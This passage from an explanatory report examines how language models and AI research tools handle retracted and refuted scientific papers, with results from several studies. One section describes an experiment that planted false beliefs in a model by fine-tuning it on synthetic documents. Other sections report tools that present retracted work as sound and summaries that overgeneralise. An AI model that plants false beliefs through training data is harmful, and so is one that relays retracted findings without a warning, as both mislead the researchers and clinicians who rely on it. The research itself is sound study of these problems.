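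The MDPI set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and none could look anything up. The results don't apply to current commercial chatbots, which are larger and can often search the web.

### The effect of an author's reputation

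Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of commercial chatbots on a task a careful author might give them, checking a reference list. In April 2025, Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty of the publications were the most cited retracted papers of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's leaderboard. Another 50 were his most cited unretracted papers, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

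On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. This fourfold difference suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author. If so, some of their correct answers were also guesses based on Boldt's reputation, and they recognized even fewer of the retracted papers than their correct answers suggest.

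Author names may also explain why false alarms were so much more common in Metze's test than in Thelwall's, where the models saw only titles, abstracts and main texts, without author names. Metze's prompt also differed because it asked the models to pick out the retracted papers in a list, which implies that there are some.

In July the team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. The chatbots now used an in-between category, calling papers "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Metze considers such answers useless in practice, although a warning to check is arguably safer than a confident error.

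The products included ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, but Retraction Watch does not name the versions. Companies change the models behind these products every few months, so the averages describe a set of 2025 chatbots that can no longer be tested. Some of the chatbots may have searched the web, which would make the low score more surprising.

### What the training text contains

One possible reason for these failures is that the models' training data didn't include the retraction notices. Companies seldom publish their training corpora, but some research groups do. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, an October 2026 preprint by Sébastien Gracia, looks for retracted papers in peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers from the Allen Institute for AI. This corpus is part of Dolma, a larger one built for training language models.

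Gracia took 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 from the Retraction Watch Database and searched peS2o for papers with the same title and year. He used only titles that were unique and at least 30 characters long, since a short title such as "Introduction" could match many papers. He found 12,651 matches.

The matching rule failed his planned test on 30 randomly chosen cases, with only 25 correct. He left the rule unchanged and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 (96.7%) were correct. Applying that rate to the 12,651 matches gives about 12,229 retracted papers in the corpus, with a range of roughly 11,700 to 12,500. That is about a third of the papers he searched for, and nearly half of those in health and biology.

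This is a reasonable fix, because he didn't adjust the rule to pass the second check. The checking is weaker, because Claude, a language model from Anthropic, did all of it and no person reviewed the retraction matches. About 3% of the matches also lead to another publication of the same work.

For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o alone could not learn about those retractions. If the sample is representative, this applies to roughly 9,700 papers.

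Not all retracted papers contain false findings. The reasons for the matched retractions include errors or unreliable results (27%), paper mills or manipulated peer review (22%), problems with images (17%), plagiarism (11%) and duplicate publication (10%).

A corpus also contains later papers that rely on the retracted ones. Gracia tried to count these in peS2o but found that the corpus keeps almost no reference lists. Only three of the 3,001 papers he checked had one. If an author marked a cited paper as "retracted" only in the bibliography, the training text would therefore lack that warning.

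He counted citations in OpenAlex instead, and had Claude read 32 of those made at least a year after retraction to see how they used the retracted work. This check also failed. It required 28 confirmed citations, but Claude could confirm only 24, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia treats them as individual cases, not a measurement, but they fit Hsiao and Schneider's much larger count.

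Missing retraction notices can explain why a model fails on an obscure paper, but they are a poor explanation for failures on the famous papers in Thelwall's tests. Commercial models are also trained on news sites and encyclopedias, which covered many of those retractions at length.

### Choosing between two versions of a law

Gracia also tested whether models can tell a corrected text from the original, using European Union laws, which have a similar problem. When a published law contains a mistake, the EU issues a corrigendum, a separate notice with the right wording, and leaves the original document unchanged. In a public dataset of EU law for training models, 95.5% of the corrected passages that he could test still had the wrong wording. He changed the rule for this search after it failed its first check, so the figure is less reliable than the one for retractions.

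He wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction and put them to five models without supplying any documents. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct. More than half of the 295 answers matched neither the original nor the corrected law. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) matched the original, erroneous text. For example, all five models answered that a particular food packaging test was optional, as in the original, but the corrigendum makes it mandatory. Only one of the 295 answers was a form of "I don't know".

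Next Gracia showed the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applies. With no other information, they chose the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. He showed them 236 pairs in both orders, and they chose the same wording both times for only 44.

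The results changed when he labelled each passage as the original or the corrigendum and gave its date. The four larger models then chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, whatever order the passages came in. Mistral 7B, by far the smallest model, did so 65% of the time.

This test was easy because the prompt explained that one passage came from a corrigendum and the labels showed which. It also used no retracted papers. A retraction usually offers no corrected wording to choose, and a user who asks about a treatment won't have the paper and its retraction notice side by side. The larger models could apply a correction when it was in the prompt, but the test didn't measure the effect of a label in the training text.

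Gracia also did not show that errors in the datasets he searched caused the wrong answers. He expected a model trained on a legal corpus that includes the uncorrected laws to favour the wrong wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Both were older models that fill in missing words, so the comparison may not apply to chatbots. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool he used, though he registered his methods in advance and reported the predictions that failed.

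### Why the notice and the paper stay apart

None of these studies traced how a model stores information about retractions, so the explanations for the failures are hypotheses, supported at best by experiments on other kinds of facts.

The simplest explanation for a model repeating a retracted finding is that its training text contains the finding far more often than the retraction notice. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favour the claim that appears more often or in a source that looks trustworthy. A retracted paper that was peer-reviewed and has many uncritical citations has both advantages.

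A retraction notice often doesn't repeat the paper's claim. It identifies the paper by title, authors and journal, and gives a reason such as unreliable data. One of Thelwall's 61 claims was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. To answer a question about this claim correctly, a model would have to connect the claim with the paper it came from, and that paper with its retraction. If the model learned these two facts from separate documents, it may not combine them.

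Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of combination with invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing." The models could repeat each fact, and they usually named the birthplace of Russ's spouse correctly if they could write out the intermediate step first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

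The same question became easier when both facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. If the same holds for retractions, a model should learn more from a news story that describes a claim and its retraction together than from a bare notice on a journal's website. This could be why GPT-4o mini responded cautiously to the retracted claims about ivermectin and face masks, which journalists had covered at length.

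Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small language model to find the cause. The model processed its input through a stack of eight layers, and they trained it from scratch on made-up symbols linked by relations. Given a two-step question, the lower layers worked out the item in the middle, which for a retraction would be the paper. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact about that item, and often couldn't. In training on single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had only learned to turn it into output. The model managed the second step only for facts it had already used as the second step of a two-step question during training.

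*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning stores a new fact in a form the model can use to answer a question, but the second step needs the fact in a form the model can look up. Models combined facts much better when training stored them in the form used for lookup.

Large language models can sometimes combine two facts they learned separately. When Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B one invented fact and relied on its existing knowledge for the other, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both, without writing out any steps. None of these experiments exactly reproduced the situation of a chatbot, which learns about both a paper and its retraction during its main training.

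A failure to combine facts also can't be the whole explanation. In his 2026 test, Thelwall gave the models the title and abstract and asked directly about the retraction, so they had only one connection to make. They still missed more than four-fifths of the papers. If combining facts were the main obstacle, DeepSeek R1 should have had an advantage because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, yet it recognised the fewest. Thelwall suggests that the models may have lost the information during training, or may have stored it in a way that a title and abstract don't bring up, but he can't tell which from his data.

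An experiment by Slocum and colleagues gives reason to doubt that printing the notice on the paper itself would solve the problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was false and had been planted to mislead language models. In another, the warning also listed which parts were untrue.

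The warnings weakened the effect of absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but made little or no difference to plausible ones, which the model still learned to treat as true from training on the documents. The model could understand the warnings, and when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily identified them as false.

Retracted findings are usually plausible, or they would not have passed peer review. But the analogy is limited because the researchers repeated each false claim across thousands of documents in a short burst of extra training, while an obscure retracted paper may appear once or twice among billions of pages. A single paper might teach a model very little, with or without a warning. No one has yet run this experiment with real retracted papers, so it isn't known whether labeling them in the training data would work as well as labeling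 them in a prompt.

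## Do AI search and literature-review tools warn their users?

Unlike a model answering from memory, tools that look papers up can find a retraction issued last week. In 2025 tests by researchers, librarians and journalists, these tools still often presented retracted papers as sound evidence. Results depended on the tool, how much publicity the retraction had received and whether the user asked about it.

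### Where a warning gets lost

Aaron Tay, in *Retrieval Augmented Generation and academic search engines*, lists research tools that use retrieval, some from start-ups, such as Elicit, Scite and Consensus, and others from large companies, such as Elsevier's Scopus AI and Clarivate's Web of Science Research Assistant. In all of them, a warning can be lost at any step: the query, the index of papers, the ranking of the matches, the text that reaches the model or the written summary.

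Queries usually describe a topic, so they match papers on that topic better than they match a short retraction notice. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes an example from a small test by the library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The librarians searched three tools for a 2021 paper, retracted in May 2025, on tamoxifen and breast cancer that has spread to the brain. One of the tools, SciSpace, returned the paper but not the retraction note, although both had appeared in the same journal.

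The index can lack the information too. Stade and Williams, in *Retraction without Traction* (2026), point out that AI research tools mostly read records compiled by large scholarly databases, not the journals' own pages. Consensus, for example, uses the corpus of Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. If a database omits a retraction, the tools that rely on it will miss it unless they have another source. OpenAIRE, an EU-supported scholarly database, has no field for retractions, so the only sign a tool could find there is the word "RETRACTED" at the start of a title.

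Databases differ widely in which papers they list as retracted. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a preprint, compared 11 of them on a combined list of 85,392 items and found low agreement, even after allowing for the papers each database covers. Tesseract Academy compared four registers in 2026 and found 137,243 identifiers that at least one of them listed as retracted. Only 19% of these appeared in all four registers, and 43% appeared in just one. Coverage explains part of that gap, because one of the four, Europe PMC, holds mainly life-science papers.

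The best databases flag nearly all retracted papers, though. Of 20,779 papers from the Retraction Watch Database that Tesseract Academy found in OpenAlex, only 22 had no retraction flag. Flagging was also nearly complete in the random sample from *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*. But Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025) found that OpenAlex misclassified papers between December 2023 and March 2024 because it had merged accurate details from Crossref into a single yes-or-no field. Tools that took their data from OpenAlex during those months could have inherited the mistakes.

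An index may also hold an outdated copy of a paper. Most open repositories, where researchers deposit their manuscripts, lack an adequate way to show that a journal later corrected or retracted the work, according to The Publication Plan's *Retractions and corrections are falling under the radar* (2025). In the cancer library's test, SciSpace offered a PDF of the tamoxifen paper with no retraction mark, probably because it had stored the file before the retraction. PubMed and the publisher's website showed prominent red warnings.

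The clearest evidence on the later steps comes from a test that Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran around mid-2025. His *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares how research tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. One was a much-criticised *Nature Communications* article on mentoring in science. The other was quietly retracted in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. The only discussion of it that Tay found was a Retraction Watch post and one comment on PubPeer, a website where researchers criticise published papers. He turned each paper's title into a question so that the tools would be likely to retrieve the paper.

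A tool's ranking can affect whether users see a retracted paper at all. Scopus AI left the mentoring article out of its results, which is a blunt way to avoid the problem. Scite's ordinary search listed the second paper and labelled it as retracted, but its AI assistant did not return it, even when Tay filtered by journal and year. SciSpace returned it only after similar filtering. Tay suggests that some tools rank retracted papers far down, and that the mentoring article still appeared because it had many citations. He calls this speculation, and the tools' makers would have to confirm it.

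A correct label in the database may not reach the model. Scite's assistant and Clarivate's Primo Research Assistant both had records that marked a paper as retracted, but both summarised it without a warning, probably because the label was in a separate field and the model received only the title and some text. Undermind, another research tool, did not mention the retraction of the mentoring article but did mention the quiet one. Tay traced the difference to Undermind's reference lists, where only the second paper's title included the word "RETRACTED".

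Ai2 ScholarQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the opposite results. It described the criticism and retraction of the mentoring article but summarised the quietly retracted article as sound. Tay thinks it picked up the first retraction from other papers that discussed it, and no journal article had discussed the second. If so, tools can detect only notorious retractions this way, since Hsiao and Schneider found that only about one in twenty citing passages acknowledged a retraction.

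*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that when a model writes the summary, the last step, it has no principled way to discount a bad document that the search has returned, because the document looks as legitimate as the rest. Reliance on a bad document is also harder for a reader to catch than an invented reference, because the source exists. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across every page, Google's NotebookLM, ChatGPT (running the o3 model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro all summarised it without mentioning the retraction. He found that AI tools often missed such stamps unless the user asked directly whether the paper was retracted.

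Stade and Williams attribute the tools' poor performance to the metadata, not the models. Undermind's results support this explanation, because the tool succeeded only when the title contained the warning. But Scite's assistant and Primo failed even with accurate records, and the stamped PDFs themselves contained the warning. Better databases would remove one cause of failure, but the software would still have to pass the warning to the model, and the model would still have to mention it.

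### Nine tools and fifteen retracted papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of these tools. Between June and September 2025, the researchers, at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three research tools. They used 15 retracted papers from Retraction Watch's records, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

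They asked five questions about each paper, in an order that a researcher new to a topic might follow:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by its title and authors.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

The researchers removed any retraction label from the titles they entered. They asked every question twice, for a total of 1,350 answers, and started a new chat for each paper. Two researchers marked each answer as correct or incorrect. For the first three questions, an answer that included the retracted paper without a warning counted as an error.

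| Tool and version | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose mark changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 | 19 |
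| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers for just over half of the papers. None of the three tools sold for research gave fully correct answers for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on rarely updated databases, though the study did not test this.

The all-five-correct score is harsh. A tool that got each question right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all five correctly for only 44% of papers. Vague warnings also counted as errors, so a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized." A tool that always fails one type of question scores zero, however well it does on the others. This may have lowered the research tools' scores, since some of them answer mainly from the text of papers. When the cancer library asked SciSpace's chat function whether the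 tamoxifen paper was retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this.

The overview column is closer to the situation that matters, in which a researcher asks about a topic without knowing that one of the papers is retracted. The rate of including a retracted paper without a warning ranged from 13% for Copilot to 53% for SciSpace. The gap between research tools and general chatbots is much smaller here, and Consensus and ScienceOS had the same rate as Claude and Perplexity. Overall, the research tools included a retracted paper without a warning in 20 of 45 cases, and the general chatbots in 23 of 90. With three research tools and 15 papers, that difference is only suggestive.

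Those rates could be too low as a guide to everyday use, because the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever it didn't mention the retracted paper, even if the tool had failed to find it. They could also be too high, because each query used the retracted paper's own keywords, which makes the paper more likely to appear than in an ordinary search. ChatGPT 4 supplied the keywords, which may have given ChatGPT a small advantage.

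To check whether the tools were failing to find papers, the researchers later asked the first two questions about a control group of unretracted articles. The tools found the article in up to 90% of cases, so some may have filtered out retracted papers. But the researchers tested newer versions of the tools, and 90% was the best result, not the average. The control group therefore shows that a tool can find a specific paper from its keywords, but not how many of the 2025 omissions were due to filtering.

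The choice of papers also matters. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, and the ten most cited include Wakefield's article and an early study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, whose retractions made headlines. The ten also include a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 and replaced it with a corrected analysis, so an answer that repeats its main finding is less misleading than one that repeats Wakefield's. A larger set of obscure papers would test the tools better.

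Labenbacher and colleagues analysed a tenth tool, OpenEvidence, separately. It is open only to health professionals, covers only medical literature, and had data on some of the 15 papers. It did well on topic overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted articles. A doctor who relied on its overviews might seldom come across a retracted paper, but could not use the tool to check whether a particular paper had been retracted.

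### Questions drawn from retracted papers

Other tests asked questions that a set of retracted papers would answer. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his colleagues tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in this way with 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. ChatGPT cited unretracted papers for other questions, but Gu's team noted that it may not have recognised which papers were retracted.

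Labenbacher and colleagues say the same study found that ChatGPT referred to retracted work without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70% of prompts, but five cases out of 21 is 24%. The two accounts may count different things. For example, one may count answers that named a retracted paper, and the other answers that used its content. Until that is clear, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT relied on retracted work.

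A similar study by Yao and colleagues (2025), which looked at 93 retracted articles on stem cells and three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok), produced a much higher figure. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, reports that the chatbots' answers drew on 84 of the articles (90%). That figure pools the three chatbots, so each one may have used fewer.

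In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools marketed for research questions based on the 21 retracted papers in Gu's study. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

The developers' replies help explain why results varied between tools. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, said the company had lacked good retraction data until recently. It had since begun combining data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five of the papers instead of 18. The Allen Institute said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers, which fits Tay's guess that ScholarQA picked up retractions only from papers that discussed them. Perplexity said it did not claim to be completely accurate.

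Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flagged and was still gathering other sources. OpenAlex flags nearly every retracted paper it holds, so the five retracted papers that Elicit cited need another explanation. Elicit may have added the filter after the June test or held second copies of the papers under other identifiers, but the article does not establish the cause.

Consensus's improvement is the best evidence so far that a company can fix much of the problem quickly. It also makes the Graz results harder to interpret. The researchers collected data from June to September, while Consensus was changing its system, so some of its answers may come from before the change and some from after. That could be one reason about a quarter of Consensus's marks differed between the first and second attempts, the most of any tool.

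Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that even his organisation's database is not comprehensive, because accurate entries require manual work and nobody has the resources to do it all. Publishers also mark papers in different ways. A tool that filters on the word "retracted" would miss an expression of concern, which the user might also want to know about.

All of these tests deliberately steer the tools towards retracted papers, so their failure rates don't describe the average answer. *Dead Science Walking* makes the difference explicit by proposing a score for AI research systems:

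*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the formula divides by one. An answer supported by 20 papers, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.95. Because so few papers are retracted, a system that draws broadly on PubMed or Semantic Scholar would often score about 0.998, or roughly two bad citations per thousand, without doing any checks. A high average on ordinary questions could therefore hide frequent failures on topics where retracted papers cluster, such as the stem-cell work that Yao's team chose. Someone testing a tool needs separate scores for ordinary questions and contested topics.

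### Deep-research agents

Several companies offer "deep research" modes, in which the model runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report. Tay tested these on only two papers, but they did better than most of the specialised tools. OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's all flagged the retraction of the mentoring article, and OpenAI's and Google's also flagged the quiet retraction.

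They did better because they searched the open web, where they found the Retraction Watch post, while the specialised tools searched only scholarly records. The result may not hold for most retracted papers, because journals retract thousands a year and most get no news coverage. Tay did not test a paper whose only trace of retraction was the journal's own notice.

Thelwall concludes that models can't separate valid from retracted studies unless they are allowed to check online and actually do so. ChatGPT's o3 model could search the web when Tay uploaded the retracted PDF, but it summarised the file without looking the paper up. An agent that searches for other discussions of a paper may come across its retraction, but an agent given the complete PDF has little reason to search.

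### Tools for systematic reviews

Retractions matter more in systematic reviews, where a retracted trial can change the combined result, as Xu and colleagues showed. Reviewers can now use AI tools to find studies, screen them and copy their details into tables. Elicit, for example, automatically fills in tables with each study's characteristics and conclusions.

MSK Library's test shows how a user could miss a retraction. Elicit did better than the other two tools, since the full text it displayed contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout and its PDF had a stamp on every page. But its summary gave no sign of the retraction, so a reviewer relying on it would have had to open the paper to find out. Consensus gave no warning either, though it linked to the publisher's page, which did. MSK Library warns that the tables often leave out the retraction too. The library tested only one paper, so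 its test can't show how often these tools fail to warn users.

Extracting data from uploaded files carries the same risk. Tay gave Scite's assistant, Elicit and SciSpace both stamped and unstamped PDFs of his retracted paper, and none of them recognised from either version that it was retracted. The only clue in the unstamped file was a small "Check for updates" badge beside the title, which a person could click to find the retraction. A review team that saved its PDFs a year before extracting the data would learn of a later retraction only if someone clicked that badge or checked the references separately.

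None of these tests followed a tool through a complete review, from first search to final analysis. So they can't show how many retracted trials would get past human reviewers, who may check the status of every included study at the end. They do show that reviewers should not rely on the tool for that check.

### The newest models

Evidence on 2026 products is thin. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal published two examples of ChatGPT recommending retracted work. In one, it recommended the Wansink paper on soy labels. In the other, they asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

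Both examples are anecdotes. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version or report whether it searched the web or how many other questions they tried. The TIGIT case is still informative, because the journal had retracted the paper more than two years earlier and a single lookup would have revealed the retraction. The paper also had 529 citations, 60 of them after the retraction, so a ranking that favours well-cited work would have put it near the top.

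Most systematic tests of retrieval tools date from 2025, and results for language models go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, which the paper defines as retaining a fifth or less of the original effect, and another 34% had weakened. One of the expired findings is that models tend to invent citations, although some still do.

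Failures to flag retractions have not necessarily declined as fast as invented references. Better training can reduce invented references because the fault lies in the model. A more capable model may be more likely to look a paper up or notice a retraction stamp on a page, but it can't report a retraction that is missing from everything the search returns. Changes in a tool's data can also matter more than a new model. Within about two months, Consensus went from citing 18 of the 21 retracted papers to citing five, and its cofounder credited better retraction data. The 2025 figures are therefore a weak guide to any particular product in late 2026.

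## What happens to findings that are refuted but never retracted?

Better retraction data can't help with a refuted finding that no journal has retracted, such as Bem's. Readers learn of the contrary evidence only if they come across the later study or another author mentions it. Citation studies from before ChatGPT show that most authors who cite a refuted finding don't mention the evidence against it.

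### Citations after a failed replication

Three large projects repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*, respectively. In the psychology project, 97% of the original experiments had statistically significant results, but only 39% of the repeats did. In each of the other two projects, about 60% of the findings replicated.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to 80 of the original papers. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap was about the same before and after the replication results came out.

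Of roughly 2,000 later papers citing studies that had failed to replicate, only 12% acknowledged the failure, even counting those that merely described the evidence as mixed. Hsiao and Schneider found a lower figure for retractions (5.4%), but they used a different method and studied a different field. The replication projects were also much better known than most retraction notices.

The 12% figure is better supported than the claim in the paper's title. The main analysis covered only replications whose outcomes experts had bet on in advance, which left out more than half of the psychology project. In psychology alone, the citation gap is small and not statistically significant, and an earlier study by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found no difference there. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, but acknowledge that they could not test this.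 The replication projects usually repeated only one experiment from each paper, so other results in a "failed" paper may hold up.

A failed replication seems to do little to reduce citations to the original study in the first few years. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications from the psychology project and found little evidence that citations to the original studies changed in response.

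Citations can fall substantially over a longer period. Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024) reports that citations to John Bargh, a psychologist known for research on how subtle cues influence behaviour, had fallen to 49% of their 2014 peak without any finding of fraud. But his case was unusually public. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman had featured the work in a popular book and later wrote to Bargh to express doubts, and many similar results then failed to replicate. Part of the drop may also be the usual decline in citations with age.

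*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four psychological effects. One was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who use it on one task have less left for the next. The best-known experiment, from 1998, tested 67 people and found a very large effect of 2.05 standard deviations. In a 2016 replication, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The replications of the other three effects were about as large or larger, and they also found almost no effect.

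The researchers read 604 articles that cited the original studies shortly before or after the replications, and judged whether each article used the study to support the effect. For the 1998 ego depletion study, 79% of citations were favourable before the replication and 77% after. Only about a fifth of the later articles cited the replication, and that share did not grow between 2017 and 2019. Citations changed more after the facial feedback replication, which tested the idea that smiling makes things seem funnier. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of articles citing the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

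Authors may have good reasons to reject a replication. Across the four effects, 60 articles cited both the original study and the replication but favoured the original, and about half of them explained why. Most of the counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected concerned differences in method. For example, the 23 laboratories had used a computer task from a lesser-known 2014 study of ego depletion instead of the 1998 procedure. At least 88% of the few later articles that cited the 2014 study also cited the replication.

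### Medical claims contradicted by trials

In medicine, randomised trials sometimes contradict observational studies, which follow people without assigning them a treatment. In 1993, two observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to about a 40% lower risk of heart disease. In 2000, a large randomised trial, HOPE, found no benefit (relative risk 1.05, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.16).

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, sampled articles citing the 1993 studies at three dates:

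| Year of citing articles | Favourable to vitamin E | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Opinion shifted, and citations to the two studies fell faster than normal. By 2006, their yearly citations had fallen to 20% of the 1997 level, compared with 55% for all articles from the same journal and year. But half of the authors citing the studies in 2005 still supported vitamin E, and more than a third of the 2005 articles did not cite HOPE.

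Two other claims had even more support. In 2006, 62.5% of articles citing an influential 1981 review on beta-carotene and cancer were still favourable, ten years after large trials had found that beta-carotene had no benefit or was even harmful. The favourable articles did not consider those trials. Of the articles citing a study that suggested oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease, 61.7% were favourable, but the main contradicting trial was only two years old.

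These percentages overstate how many doctors still believed the claims, because people who defend a claim are more likely to cite the study behind it. Tatsioni and colleagues therefore also sampled articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Even among those, only 41% were unfavourable to vitamin E.

### How selective citation builds a consensus

A literature can also favour a weak claim from the beginning. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, are damaged by beta amyloid that the fibres themselves produce, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used.

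Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. The supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, which suggests that citing authors were avoiding the results rather than the researchers.

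Review articles then spread the claim further without adding data. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. He found that 63% of the chains supporting the claim passed through a single review. Some authors also changed what their sources had reported. One experiment found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other authors cited a hypothesis as fact, although nobody had tested it in the meantime.

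Greenberg's map shows how a claim can come to look well supported when the evidence for it is thin, without fraud or a retraction. It doesn't prove that the claim in his example is false. He chose that example himself, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

A language model trained on this literature would learn from many passages that support the claim and few that question it. A search tool that ranks papers by citations would put the four supportive papers near the top. A tool that summarised the literature accurately could therefore still mislead its user about whether the claim is true.

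### Summaries broader than the paper

Models can add errors of their own when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category of people or things instead of the participants in the study
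- put a past result in the present tense
- turned a finding into a recommendation

According to one abstract, two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but left out the doses, the 26-week time frame and the lack of effect on body mass index.

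Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised them, between 46 and 93 of the summaries did, depending on the model and the prompt. The paper's widely quoted figure of 26–73% "overgeneralisation" is the difference between the summaries and the abstracts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

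Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they had a broad conclusion, though 40 of the 100 summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one, and the test narrowly missed significance. Experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not differ significantly from the full articles either. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

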